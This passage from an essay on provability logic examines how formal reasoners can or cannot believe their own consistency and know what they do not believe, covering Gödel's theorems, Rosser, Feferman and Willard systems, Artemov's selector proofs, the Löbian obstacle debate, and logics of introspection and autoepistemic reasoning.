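2. ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥. The contrapositive of line 1.
3. ¬□¬□⊥. From line 2 and the axiom.

So S believes that T cannot prove a contradiction, and it believes that T does not prove this belief. Both beliefs are true. The Encyclopedia.com article *Provability Logic* gives the two-way version, ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, as a theorem of provability logic, the modal logic of □. The consistency statement is therefore equivalent to its own unprovability, as Gödel's sentence G is.

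S also gains some modest beliefs that T could not have. T refutes 2 + 2 = 5, so T can prove that it would be inconsistent if it also proved 2 + 2 = 5. With the new axiom, S concludes that T cannot prove 2 + 2 = 5.

We can picture S as an agent that keeps a log of whatever it can derive without the extra axiom, where □φ means that φ will eventually appear in the log. The agent believes ¬□⊥ and also believes, correctly, that ¬□⊥ will never appear there. These beliefs have the form that Smullyan called peculiar, ψ together with ¬□ψ, but neither is false, because the log does not record everything the agent believes. D1 fails, since S proves ¬□⊥ but does not prove □¬□⊥. D2 and D3 still hold, because T proves them.

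Now let the log cover everything. Write □_S for provability in S. S can check that ¬□⊥ is one of its own axioms, so it proves □_S¬□⊥: it believes that it believes T to be consistent. D1 holds again, and there is no longer a belief that S holds while believing that it doesn't. But the belief S now needs, if it is to vouch for itself, is ¬□_S⊥, and Gödel's theorem applies to S just as it applied to T. S cannot prove it. Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* makes the same point about ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which still cannot prove its own consistency after we add the axiom that the old ZFC was consistent. (One can repeat the addition, and a later section follows that sequence.)

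An agent can therefore hold a belief of this kind as long as its notion of "what I can prove" covers less than it can in fact prove. Once the notion covers the rest, the agent believes that it holds the belief, but the belief is then only about what the agent could prove earlier.

### Believing that one believes everything

Let U be T with the opposite axiom, □⊥, which is ¬Con(T). If T is consistent, so is U, because otherwise T would prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

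U believes that T proves a contradiction. A contradiction implies everything, so U believes □φ for every sentence φ. U can verify that every proof in T is also a proof in U, so it also believes □_Uφ for every φ. For example, U believes that it believes that 0 = 1 and that 2 + 2 = 5, but it believes neither and can prove that both are false.

Widening the box removed the mismatch in S, but it makes no difference to U. All three derivability conditions hold for □_U, but U lacks stability, Smullyan's term for never believing that one has a belief one lacks. So a consistent reasoner that obeys D1 never believes that it lacks a belief it has, but even if it meets all three conditions, it may still believe that it has a belief it lacks.

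The recipe for S can make a consistent theory inconsistent. U is consistent but proves □_U⊥, so adding Con(U) to U produces a contradiction. The recipe worked for Peano Arithmetic because its theorems are true.

The consistent theory U proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in U, even though it also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not code such a proof. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, states this as a theorem: T + ¬Con(T) remains consistent when we add, for each number n, the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction". A contradiction could use only finitely many of these sentences, and T already proves each of them.

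Every consistent theory of this sort has a model, a structure in which all its axioms are true. In a model of U, the element that codes the proof of 0 = 1 is a non-standard number, an extra element larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other number one could reach by counting. No finite list of sentences corresponds to it. The axioms of T are too weak to exclude such elements.

### The same theorems under another description

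S has beliefs about someone else's proofs. Another approach is to have the reasoner describe its own proofs differently. In a crude example from Grobner, □\*φ means "φ is provable, and φ is not the sentence 0 = 1". If T is consistent, □\* is true of exactly the theorems of T, and T proves ¬□\*⊥ immediately, because ⊥ is the sentence 0 = 1.

D2 fails here. To satisfy it, T would have to prove that □\*φ and □\*(φ → ⊥) together imply □\*⊥. Since □\*⊥ is false by definition, T would be proving that it never proves both φ and ¬φ, which is an ordinary consistency statement. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2019) describes Andrzej Mostowski's predicate, which satisfies D1 and D3 but also fails D2. It counts φ as provable if φ has a proof that is not also a proof of a contradiction.

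J. Barkley Rosser's description is less blatant. Let □ᴿφ mean that some number codes a proof of φ, and no number up to and including it codes a proof of ¬φ. A proof counts only if no refutation got there first. For a consistent T this again makes no difference to which sentences are provable, but T can now prove ¬□ᴿ⊥:

1. T has a proof of ¬⊥. Let m be its code.
2. Any proof of ⊥ with a code of m or more does not count, because the refutation m got there first.
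3. Only finitely many numbers lie below m. T checks each of them and finds that none codes a proof of ⊥.

The same argument works for every sentence that T refutes, so under this description T also believes that it cannot prove 2 + 2 = 5. D1 holds, so T proves □ᴿ¬□ᴿ⊥. T therefore believes that it is consistent, in Rosser's sense, and believes that it believes this.

Kurahashi explains that, by Löb's theorem, no Rosser predicate satisfies both D2 and D3. Which conditions fail depends on the order of the proofs. Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna, and separately Toshiyasu Arai, built Rosser predicates that satisfy D2. Arai also built some that satisfy D3, and David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found some that satisfy neither. D2 can fail even though T can assemble a proof of ψ from proofs of φ and φ → ψ. The assembled proof has a larger code than either of those proofs, and T may be unable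 to rule out a refutation of ψ with a smaller code.

Solomon Feferman kept the usual notion of proof but changed the description of the axioms. If the axioms of Peano Arithmetic are listed in order, an axiom counts for Feferman only if it belongs to a consistent initial stretch of the list. *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* (2018) states this description precisely. Peano Arithmetic can prove that any given finite part of itself is consistent, so for each of its axioms, it can prove that the axiom counts. It can also prove that the axioms that count never lead to a contradiction, because a proof uses only finitely many axioms, each from some consistent initial stretch, and the longest of these stretches contains them all.

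*Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that Feferman's predicate applies to the same sentences as the standard one, though Peano Arithmetic proves the consistency statement only for Feferman's. Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3. D3 depends on the fact that a finite check can confirm a proof. To confirm that a proof uses only axioms Feferman's predicate allows, one must also know that some stretch of axioms is consistent, meaning that an endless search for a contradiction would find nothing.

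Peano Arithmetic does not prove the general statement that all its axioms count. If it did, it would prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense. It proves that the cautious reasoner is consistent without proving that it is itself that reasoner, much as someone can think that whoever wrote an unsigned letter is honest without remembering that they wrote it themselves.

A reasoner can even keep most of D2. Kogure and Kurahashi (2025), in *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements*, survey which combinations of conditions are compatible with a provable consistency statement. One condition is that if T proves φ → ψ, then T proves □φ → □ψ, and another is that T proves that □φ and □ψ imply □(φ and ψ). Some predicates satisfy D1, D3 and the first of these conditions while T proves ¬□⊥. Such a reasoner believes that it notices its own beliefs and draws the consequences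 of each one, but it does not believe that it always puts two separate beliefs together. However, it cannot also believe, for every φ, "I never believe both φ and ¬φ". For an ordinary reasoner, that belief is equivalent to believing ¬□⊥, because putting φ and ¬φ together gives ⊥.

Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, objects that proofs using predicates like Rosser's and Feferman's answer the wrong question. They show that 0 = 1 lacks a property that happens to belong to exactly the provable sentences, when the question was whether 0 = 1 is provable. One could instead change the reasoner so that it actually discards any proof that comes after a refutation, but Whittle thinks this makes the question trivial. The axioms of Gottlob Frege's *Grundgesetze* are inconsistent, and such a rule would make Frege's system consistent without making it a better foundation for mathematics. Both objections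 seem right. A reasoner can't find out whether its axioms are any good by adopting a rule that would hide an inconsistency in them.

Whittle proposes adding a predicate Pr, which means "provable in this very theory", with two rules. The first allows inferring Pr('A') from A, and the second allows inferring ¬Pr('A') from ¬A. The extended theory refutes 0 = 1, so it proves that it cannot prove 0 = 1, and by the first rule it proves that it proves this. If the original theory is sound, so is the extended one. The rules apply only to sentences that the reasoner has already proved or refuted, so they never let it reason from the assumption that it can prove something. D1 therefore holds, while D2 and D3 fail in general.

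This reasoner has both the belief about unprovability and the second-order belief, and its predicate covers everything it believes. But it knows little about its own limits. Whittle shows that it proves ¬Pr('A') exactly when it proves ¬A. It has no view on whether it can prove a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. The simple version also does not prove the general claim that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, though Whittle gives more elaborate versions that do.

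### Arithmetic without multiplication

Dan Willard keeps the usual description of proofs and weakens the arithmetic. Each of his systems has an axiom, built by a construction like the diagonal lemma, which states that no contradiction follows from the system's axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to Peano Arithmetic would make it inconsistent. Willard's systems remain consistent because they do not prove that every two numbers have a product.

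Consistency is connected to multiplication through the way proofs are coded as numbers. Under the two-digit scheme, the code for two joined proofs has about as many digits as their separate codes combined, so it is roughly the size of the product of those codes and far larger than their sum. A reasoner that believes any two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product, therefore cannot use the ordinary argument for D2, which assumes that two proofs can always be joined. The argument for D3 requires even larger numbers, because a proof that a proof exists is much longer than the original.

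Whether a system can recognise its own consistency also depends on the method of proof. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), Willard reports that some systems with unrestricted addition can do so for semantic tableaux. This method proves a sentence by showing that every attempt to describe a situation in which it is false leads to a contradiction. It has no rule of modus ponens, so the reasoner cannot directly chain its results together. For ordinary proofs, which rely on modus ponens, the arithmetic must be weaker still. Work by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay, Edward Nelson, and Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris showed that merely assuming every number has a successor prevents a natural system from recognising its own consistency under such proofs.

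These systems avoid Whittle's complaint about changing the subject, because their axiom is about their own proofs. But they are hard to recommend to an agent that needs arithmetic. To trust itself while using modus ponens, the agent must leave open whether one can always add 1. It also asserts its own consistency without deriving it, and Willard argues from outside the system that this assertion does no harm.

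### Checking one proof at a time

Sergei Artemov accepts ordinary arithmetic, ordinary proofs and all three derivability conditions, and disputes that ¬□⊥ is the right way to state consistency. For David Hilbert, who hoped to secure mathematics by proving it consistent, consistency was a claim about each derivation separately, according to Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*. A consistency proof would then have two parts: an operation that turns any derivation D into a proof that D does not end in a contradiction, and a proof that the operation always works. Artemov calls the pair a selector proof, and gives one for Peano Arithmetic that Peano Arithmetic can itself carry out:

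1. Given D, compute a bound n on the complexity of the sentences in it.
2. Write down a definition of truth for sentences of complexity up to n. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its sentences at once, but it can do so for each n.
3. Prove that the axioms in D are true in this sense and that the rules preserve truth, so that every line of D is true.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, conclude that D does not end in 0 = 1.

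Peano Arithmetic proves that this recipe produces a correct proof for every D. Let C(x) be the sentence "x does not code a proof of a contradiction". The reasoner believes that, for every x, it can prove C(x). It does not believe that C(x) holds for every x, because that is the consistency statement. So it has the general second-order belief without the general first-order belief, although no derivability condition fails. To get from the second-order belief to the first-order one, it would need to believe that, for every x, if it can prove C(x), then C(x) is true, and Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust.

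No such trust is needed for a particular proof. For any specific number t and sentence φ, Peano Arithmetic proves "if t codes a proof of φ, then φ". If t codes a proof of φ, then φ is a theorem, and if it doesn't, a finite check shows that it doesn't. Artemov uses this principle, called explicit reflection, to show that selector proofs add no new theorems. They yield C(n) for each particular n, but Peano Arithmetic could already prove each C(n) by checking n.

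Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that the selector proof refutes the view that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The sentence ¬□⊥ contains the quantifier "for every x", which in some models of arithmetic also ranges over non-standard numbers. Those numbers do not code real derivations, so on Artemov's view ¬□⊥ is a stronger claim than consistency.

The most serious difficulty is that selector proofs are too easy to construct. One recipe starts by checking whether a given x codes a proof of a contradiction. If it doesn't, the recipe writes out the check as a proof of C(x). If it does, the recipe uses the contradiction to prove C(x), since a contradiction proves anything. Grobner shows that every theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can verify that this recipe always works. An inconsistent theory can verify this too, and its "proof of consistency" would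 then rely on its inconsistency.

Artemov rejects such recipes as contrived. He requires a selector to come from a genuine informal proof of consistency, and the formal version only shows that the informal proof used no outside assumptions. He adds that the orthodox view also depends on informal judgement, because someone has to decide that ¬□⊥ expresses consistency and ¬□ᴿ⊥ does not. This reply is fair, but it makes his argument depend on the informal proof, which will convince only someone who already accepts the axioms of arithmetic as true.

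Grobner also defines a stricter kind of selector proof, which extracts the finitely many axioms used in a derivation and appeals to a proof that those axioms are consistent. This excludes the easy recipe. But Grobner proves that every axiomatised theory in the language of arithmetic that extends Peano Arithmetic, which includes U, has a selector proof of its own consistency of this stricter kind. U also believes that it is inconsistent, so having a selector proof of its consistency does not give a reasoner a belief in its consistency that would stop it from believing the opposite.

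In *Provability of Consistency*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Freund (2019) asks how Artemov's form of consistency could be used. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves that every number has some property that we can check case by case. If a number y lacked the property, the check would show it, and we could turn the check into a proof that contradicts the first one. So if arithmetic is consistent, every number has the property. The reasoner S can follow this argument, so it trusts T about all statements of this kind. Selector proofs do not support the argument, because y might be non-standard and Artemov's series covers only standard numbers. Freund thinks Hilbert's program was mainly about this kind of trust.

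Artemov's work clarifies what Gödel's theorem excludes. Call a selector proof compact if all the proofs it produces use axioms from one fixed finite part of Peano Arithmetic. Peano Arithmetic can prove that each of its finite parts is reliable, so a compact selector proof of consistency would let it prove ¬□⊥. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out compact selector proofs of consistency, but not others. Even so, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed that Peano Arithmetic has no selector proof of the consistency of S or of any stronger theory. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, finds infinitely many sound extensions of Peano Arithmetic whose consistency does have such a proof.

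### Acting on a logic without endorsing it

All these reasoners express their confidence in a sentence or a series of sentences. Perhaps confidence in one's own reasoning does not have to be a sentence, as *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues. The obstacle is the difficulty an agent has in proving that another agent's proofs will be reliable if the other agent reasons as powerfully as it does.

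The post starts by noting that people reason all the time without a proof that their reasoning is sound. Soundness depends on how an agent's symbols relate to its environment. A chess player who has never heard of castling can reason flawlessly from the rules they know and still be wrong about the game. No logic can guarantee its own soundness in this sense, which the post compares to David Hume's problem of induction. Still, an agent that applies its conclusions must in some sense take its reasoning to be sound, and therefore consistent. The post calls this a metalogical belief and places it outside the agent's logic L, at the point where the agent applies L to the world. With this belief, the agent can accept a proof in L from any source, including another agent, which is supposed to remove the obstacle.

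Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, replied that this only produces a new system, L′, which believes that L is sound but has no such belief about L′. Demski distinguished two beliefs the agent might have. The belief "L is sound" is harmless if it is true, but the belief "L, together with this very belief, is sound" nearly always leads to inconsistency. This is the difference between S's belief about T and the belief about itself that S cannot have.

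The post's author answered that the metalogical belief was not meant to be an axiom and did not change the agent's reasoning, and that the belief was justified if the reasoning was in fact sound. Demski replied, "Justified, perhaps, but also non-existent, right?" An agent whose reasoning is unchanged will draw no conclusion about its own soundness.

Demski later suggested a distinction between aliefs and beliefs that makes better sense of the disagreement. An agent's aliefs are the axioms and theorems that guide what it does, and its beliefs are the ones it explicitly endorses. An agent built on L alieves L, because it acts on what L proves, but it does not believe L, because nothing in L endorses L as a whole. On this reading, Gödel's theorem implies that a consistent logical agent can never explicitly endorse all of the logic it acts on.

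The two still disagreed about whether this leaves a problem. The post's author held that one agent can trust another if it tacitly relies on the logic that the other explicitly uses, and that any definition of trust by which an agent fails to trust itself is a bad one. Demski took trusting an agent to mean being willing to hand it an important task, and the post had not described an agent that would decide to do so. The metalogical belief is useless to the agent unless it affects decisions. If it does, someone has to explain how, and one can then ask which logic describes the whole agent. Demski later conceded having been too stubborn about the definition of trust, since the original work says only that Löb's theorem seems at first to create an obstacle. The exchange did not produce a design for the agent.

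Demski seems to have the stronger argument about reasoners as defined here, whose beliefs are the sentences they derive. A disposition to act on φ after proving φ is not the belief □φ → φ, just as obeying D1 is not the same as believing that one obeys it. But the post is right that the disposition is enough for much of what an agent does. Once an agent has proved φ, it can act on φ, and explicit reflection lets it say why. The sentence □φ → φ matters when the agent has to rely on a proof it has not yet seen, as it must when its plans depend on its own future conclusions or a successor's.

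### Entitlement without proof

Tacit reliance may be unavoidable, but that does not make it reasonable. Could someone be entitled to believe explicitly that their own reasoning is consistent without having proved it?

Whittle thinks that accepting a theory already involves accepting that it is consistent. One reason, which Gödel gave in a 1951 lecture quoted in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, is that whoever perceives that certain axioms and rules are correct perceives with the same certainty that they are consistent. Correct axioms are true, correct rules lead only from truths to truths, and 0 = 1 is not true. This reasoning about T cannot be carried out within T, because the reasoning uses a notion of truth that covers all of T's sentences. But a person who accepts T can follow it easily, and needs no more confidence than they already have in the axioms. On this view, one's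 entitlement to believe Con(T) is the same as one's entitlement to believe T. Willard adds that it is hard to imagine how people could motivate themselves to think at all without at least tentatively presuming that their thinking is consistent.

The obvious objection is that Frege could have said the same. He accepted the axioms of the *Grundgesetze* and could have reasoned with complete confidence from their apparent truth to their consistency, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction. Schwarz's textbook notes that an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency, so such a proof would be no reason to think a theory consistent. It is hard to see why a presumption of consistency based on accepting the theory's axioms should be more reassuring.

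The defender can reply that one can be entitled to a belief that turns out to be false. Frege was entitled to his belief until he read Russell's letter, and new evidence can end one's entitlement to any reasonable belief in the same way. This seems right, but it means that the belief in one's own consistency is only as good as one's axioms and adds nothing to the case for them.

The entitlement also covers less than it appears to. Someone who accepts T and uses the entitlement believes Con(T), and so reasons as S does. Gödel concluded that nobody can consistently say both that they perceive a definite system of axioms and rules to be correct and that it contains all their mathematics. Haim Gaifman, whom Whittle quotes, infers that self-reflection "cannot encompass the whole of our reasoning". Whittle replies that this holds only for reasoners whose notion of provability satisfies the conditions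 of Gödel's theorem, and the reasoner with the predicate Pr is a counterexample to the general claim. A reasoner that does satisfy D1 to D3 may be entitled to believe that its old axioms are consistent, but if it adopts that belief as a new axiom, the entitlement does not give it a consistent way to believe the same of the enlarged system.

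## Knowing what one does not believe

Some of the reasoners in the last section believe that certain sentences have no proof. S believes that T cannot prove 2 + 2 = 5, and Whittle's reasoner believes that it cannot prove anything it has refuted. Negative introspection is a much stronger requirement, because it covers every sentence the reasoner does not believe, including those on which it has no opinion.

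Positive introspection is easier than negative introspection, because a reasoner that has proved φ can produce the proof and check it. To establish ¬□φ by search, it would have to finish going through all possible proofs.

A reasoner can sometimes finish checking whether a sentence has a proof. The parcel reasoner's language has two basic statements, "it left on Monday" and "it arrives by Thursday", so there are four combinations of true and false. The axioms are true in two of these, and in one of those two the parcel did not leave on Monday. In propositional logic, a sentence has a proof exactly when it is true in every combination that fits the axioms, so checking four cases settles the question for any sentence φ without boxes. A designer could add a rule that checks them and yields ¬□φ whenever φ is false in a case that fits the axioms, but arithmetic has no such table of cases to check.

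### Why no program can do it

Suppose that T believes elementary arithmetic, that a program can list T's beliefs, and that T's beliefs about which programs halt are all true. Suppose also that for each sentence φ, T has a sentence N(φ) meaning "I do not believe φ", and that T believes N(φ) exactly when it does not believe φ. Let p be any program, and let H be the arithmetical sentence "p eventually halts".

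1. If p halts, T can follow the run to its end, so T proves H.
2. If p never halts, H is false, so T does not prove H. By negative introspection, T proves N(H).
3. T never proves both, because it believes N(H) only if it does not believe H.
4. So we can list T's theorems and wait. Either H or N(H) will turn up, and whichever does tells us whether p halts.

This would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no program can. So no such T exists. Assuming that T is right about halting shortens the argument but isn't necessary. No program can decide what a consistent theory containing elementary arithmetic proves, but a program could decide this for T by listing every φ and N(φ) that T believes.

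For a consistent reasoner that satisfies D1 to D3, Gödel's theorem already gives a stronger result, that the reasoner never believes ¬□φ for any φ. But the computability argument doesn't use the derivability conditions, and N can be any sentence. Redescribing one's proofs in the manner of Rosser or Feferman therefore cannot produce complete negative introspection, and some gap like the one in Whittle's reasoner is unavoidable. Asking another reasoner doesn't help either, because no mechanical reasoner, however strong, correctly identifies all the sentences that are unprovable in Peano Arithmetic.

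Manuel Bremer's *Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* gives a short version of the argument. Its example is an agent that believes only the theorems of an undecidable logic, one for which no program can tell theorems from non-theorems. A program lists the sentences of the language, and the agent is asked whether it believes each one. The agent answers yes by positive introspection if the sentence is a theorem, and no by negative introspection if it isn't. These answers would decide a logic that no algorithm can decide, so the agent's negative introspection cannot be an algorithm.

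Bremer adds that negative introspection looks especially odd in an agent whose beliefs are closed under deduction. If such an agent notices that it believes α but not γ, it can conclude at once that γ does not follow from α. Geometers tried for about two thousand years to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms, until nineteenth-century mathematicians used models to show that this was impossible. An ideal geometer who accepted only the other axioms could have learned this just by noticing that they did not believe the postulate.

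Bremer then argues that if human thinking is program-like, as functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold, people lack this capacity too, and negative introspection is "unacceptable across the board". I think this conclusion is too broad, because the argument concerns agents that believe everything that follows from what they accept. Bremer allows that a database can correctly report that it does not contain some fact, since it stores only finitely many. A person who says "I have no opinion on that" usually means that they have not formed one, which is closer to the database's report than to a claim about everything their opinions imply.

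### The logics that assume it

The standard logics of knowledge and belief nevertheless include negative introspection. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) presents S5 as a logic of knowledge and KD45 as a logic of belief, and calls negative introspection the most debatable of their axioms. Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". In S5, whatever the agent knows is true. KD45 replaces this with the weaker axiom ¬B⊥, that the agent does not believe a contradiction. Both logics also have D2 and the rule of necessitation (D1), by which Kφ (or Bφ) is a theorem if φ is.

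These logics are consistent as they stand because their languages contain no self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, adds such sentences, including one equivalent to "if I know this sentence, then φ", and argues that both logics then collapse. Both arguments are correct, but negative introspection does not cause the collapse in either case.

In S5, positive introspection follows from negative introspection and truth:

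1. φ → ¬K¬φ. If φ is true, the agent does not know that it is false.
2. φ → K¬K¬φ. From line 1 by negative introspection.
3. Kφ → K¬K¬Kφ. Line 2 with Kφ in place of φ.
4. ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ. Negative introspection, contraposed.
5. K¬K¬Kφ → KKφ. From line 4 by necessitation and D2.
6. Kφ → KKφ. From lines 3 and 5.

All three derivability conditions now hold, so Löb's theorem applies. The agent knows Kφ → φ for every φ, by necessitation, so it knows every φ, and every φ is therefore true. The paradox of the knower reaches the same result more quickly, using only truth and necessitation. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, S4, rejects negative introspection but keeps those two principles, so it also becomes inconsistent in this setting.

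In KD45, ¬B⊥ is an axiom, so by necessitation the agent believes that it is consistent. The agent is also positively introspective, and believes that it is positively introspective. By Gödel's second theorem, it therefore believes ⊥, which contradicts the axiom. Again, the argument does not use negative introspection.

Ahrenbach argues that a logic of belief should handle self-reference because people understand self-referential sentences, and because game theorists already use them when they define common knowledge as "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". The first reason is good. The second is weaker, because that sentence does not deny anyone's knowledge of it or make that knowledge conditional, and S5 remains consistent when common knowledge is added in this way.

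A theorem in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander 2003) shows the harm that negative introspection does by itself. Suppose that an agent believes elementary arithmetic, that its beliefs are closed under modus ponens, that it never believes both a sentence and its negation, and that it has both positive and negative introspection. Let β be equivalent to "I do not believe β". If the agent believed β, it would also believe that it does not believe β. By positive introspection it would believe that it does believe β, and its beliefs would conflict. So it does not believe β. By negative introspection, it believes that it does not believe β. But that is equivalent to β, so it believes β, which is a contradiction.

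Without negative introspection, the remaining assumptions are all true of provability in Peano Arithmetic, provided that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. They don't collapse as KD45 does, because they describe the agent from the outside and don't require it to believe them about itself. Adding negative introspection makes even this outside description contradictory. The theorem doesn't require a program that lists the agent's beliefs, so unlike the halting argument, it also covers minds that are not machines.

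The self-reference can be hard to spot. In one of Bolander's examples, a robot that moves blocks tries to record that it knows nothing about a striped block. The natural sentence is "for every sentence x, if x is about the striped block, I do not know x", where a sentence is about the block if it contains the block's name. This sentence contains the name, so it applies to itself. If the robot knows it, then it is true, and so the robot doesn't know it.

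One remedy is to apply the principles of knowledge and belief only to "regular" sentences, in which "I know" always applies to a particular regular sentence and never to a variable. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved that this restriction makes several otherwise inconsistent sets of principles consistent. The robot can then use the principles to reason about not knowing that the striped block is on the floor, but it cannot apply them to "I know nothing about the striped block" or "some of my beliefs are false". Bolander looks for weaker restrictions because an agent confined to regular sentences loses most of what made a predicate of knowledge attractive.

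### Ahrenbach's replacements

Ahrenbach instead drops introspection and proposes two logics that combine knowledge with belief. In both, the agent knows only truths, believes what it knows, and never believes a contradiction. The logics differ in one axiom. Under Reasonable Belief, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it does not know φ (Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ). Under Supported Belief, an agent that believes φ does not *know* that it does not know φ (Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ).

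| Principle | S5 (knowledge) | KD45 (belief) | Ahrenbach's logics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessitation and D2 | yes | yes | yes, for both |
| What one knows is true | yes | not applicable | yes |
| No contradictory beliefs | follows from truth | yes | yes |
| Positive introspection | follows from the other axioms | yes | given up for both |
| Negative introspection | yes | yes | given up for both |

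Both logics therefore give up positive and negative introspection, for knowledge and for belief. As Ahrenbach notes, restoring negative introspection for belief would also restore positive introspection. Löb's theorem would then apply again.

The two logics are the same, although Ahrenbach describes Supported Belief as the weaker axiom. Let μ be the sentence "φ, and I do not know φ". The agent cannot know μ, because it would then know φ, and μ would also be true, which means it would not know φ. The logic proves this, so by necessitation the agent knows that it does not know μ. By Supported Belief, it does not believe μ. An agent that believes φ therefore does not also believe that it does not know φ, which is Reasonable Belief.

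A more serious problem is that the replacement logics are also inconsistent with self-reference. Ahrenbach calls a logic safe if it blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, and dropping positive introspection does block it. But the new logics keep truth and necessitation for knowledge, which are enough to derive a contradiction from a sentence β equivalent to "I do not know β" (the knower paradox), just as in S5. The belief axioms on their own are consistent with arithmetic and all its self-referential sentences, because Feferman's provability predicate satisfies them. For knowledge, one would also have to give up truth or necessitation, at least for some sentences.

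### Proofs with names

All these difficulties concern the claim that no proof of φ exists. The claim that a particular text t is not a proof of φ is much tamer, because one can read t and check. In the 1990s Sergei Artemov, whose selector proofs appeared in the last section, built a logic around claims of this kind. In his Logic of Proofs, t:φ means "t is a proof of φ". The axioms, as given by Nogina (2014), in *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs*, are those of propositional logic together with:

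- s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ). If s proves φ → ψ and t proves φ, then s·t, which combines them by modus ponens, proves ψ.
- t:φ → !t:(t:φ). If t proves φ, then !t, a record of checking t, proves that it does.
- s:φ → (s+t):φ, and t:φ → (s+t):φ. Putting two texts together loses nothing that either proves.
- t:φ → φ. This is explicit reflection, which Artemov's selector proofs also used.

Each axiom also has a constant that names a proof of it. The second axiom is positive introspection with the proofs written in.

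For negative introspection, Nogina combines this logic with the ordinary box. The joint logic contains the axiom

¬t:φ → □¬t:φ.

If t is not a proof of φ, the reasoner can prove that it isn't, because checking t takes finitely many steps and can be done in arithmetic. No single text s proves ¬t:φ for every φ that t fails to prove. Any text proves only finitely many sentences, so t fails to prove infinitely many, and s would have to prove a separate theorem for each of them. The principle ¬t:φ → □¬t:φ still holds for every φ, because □ means only that some proof exists, and each failure can have its own proof.

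The joint logic also shows that the reasoner can't trust in advance its own verdict that a text is a proof. For a given text t, it can prove t:φ → φ, "if t proves φ, then φ". But it cannot in general prove □(t:φ) → φ, "if I can prove that t proves φ, then φ". When φ is ⊥, the reasoner can refute t:⊥, so t:⊥ is equivalent to ⊥ and the principle becomes □⊥ → ⊥, the consistency statement, which it cannot prove.

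Löb's principle, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, resists full translation into named proofs for a related reason. Two of its boxes can go. Nogina derives x:(□φ → φ) → l(x):φ, where l(x) is a text constructed from x. So from any proof of the soundness principle for φ, one can construct a proof of φ itself. The innermost box has to stay:

1. Suppose that, for some texts u and v, the logic proves x:(u:⊥ → ⊥) → v:⊥. This is Löb's principle for ⊥ with every box replaced.
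2. By explicit reflection, v:⊥ → ⊥. So the logic proves ¬x:(u:⊥ → ⊥), which says that x is not a proof of u:⊥ → ⊥.
3. But u:⊥ → ⊥ is itself an axiom, so some constant c names a proof of it.
4. Line 2 holds whatever text x stands for. Putting c for x contradicts line 3. (If u mentions x, the substitution changes u too, but the result is still an instance of the same axiom.)

By Löb's principle, if □φ → φ is provable, then so is φ. When a named proof replaces the box in □φ → φ, the resulting soundness principle is an axiom for every φ, so the same conclusion would make every sentence provable. Evan Goris proved that the theorems of provability logic whose boxes can all be replaced by named proofs are exactly those that are also theorems of S4.

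### Beliefs that fit themselves

People often draw conclusions from their own ignorance. Someone who would have heard about any concert in town, and has heard of none, concludes that there isn't one. If they then see a poster for a concert, they withdraw the conclusion. Such reasoning is called nonmonotonic because new premises can remove old conclusions, which never happens in ordinary logic. Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, models it as an ideally rational agent's reasoning about its own beliefs, and calls the result autoepistemic logic.

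The logic describes a finished set of beliefs. Let A be the agent's premises and E the set of everything it ends up believing. E is a *stable expansion* of A if it contains exactly the propositional consequences of these sentences taken together:

- the premises in A;
- Bφ, for every φ in E;
- ¬Bφ, for every φ not in E.

E appears in its own definition, so it is a fixed point. An agent that starts from A, adds a perfect account of what is and isn't in E, and draws all the consequences gets E back. E therefore has both kinds of introspection, since it contains Bφ for every φ in E and ¬Bφ for every φ not in E. A consistent E is also stable in Smullyan's sense, because if it contained Bφ without φ, it would also contain ¬Bφ and be inconsistent.

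TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) uses the concert as an example. Let c be "there is a concert", and let the only premise be c → Bc, "if there is a concert, I know about it". Suppose c is not in the expansion E. Then ¬Bc is in E, and ¬c follows from ¬Bc and the premise. Nothing yields c, so the supposition holds. Suppose instead that c is in E. Then Bc is in E too, but c does not follow from Bc and the premise, so this supposition fails. The agent therefore has one stable expansion, in which it believes that there is no concert. If the agent adds c to its premises because of the poster, the new expansion contains c and Bc, and no longer contains ¬c.

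One should not read every rule of thumb this way. The same course notes render "professors normally teach" as a rule about Dr. Jones: if I believe that Jones is a professor and do not believe that Jones doesn't teach, then Jones teaches. Taken literally, this rule implies that I would know if Professor Jones didn't teach, which "professors normally teach" does not imply. In *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (2011) trace some problems of default logic, another nonmonotonic logic, to this confusion. The concert example avoids this confusion because its premise is about what the agent would know.

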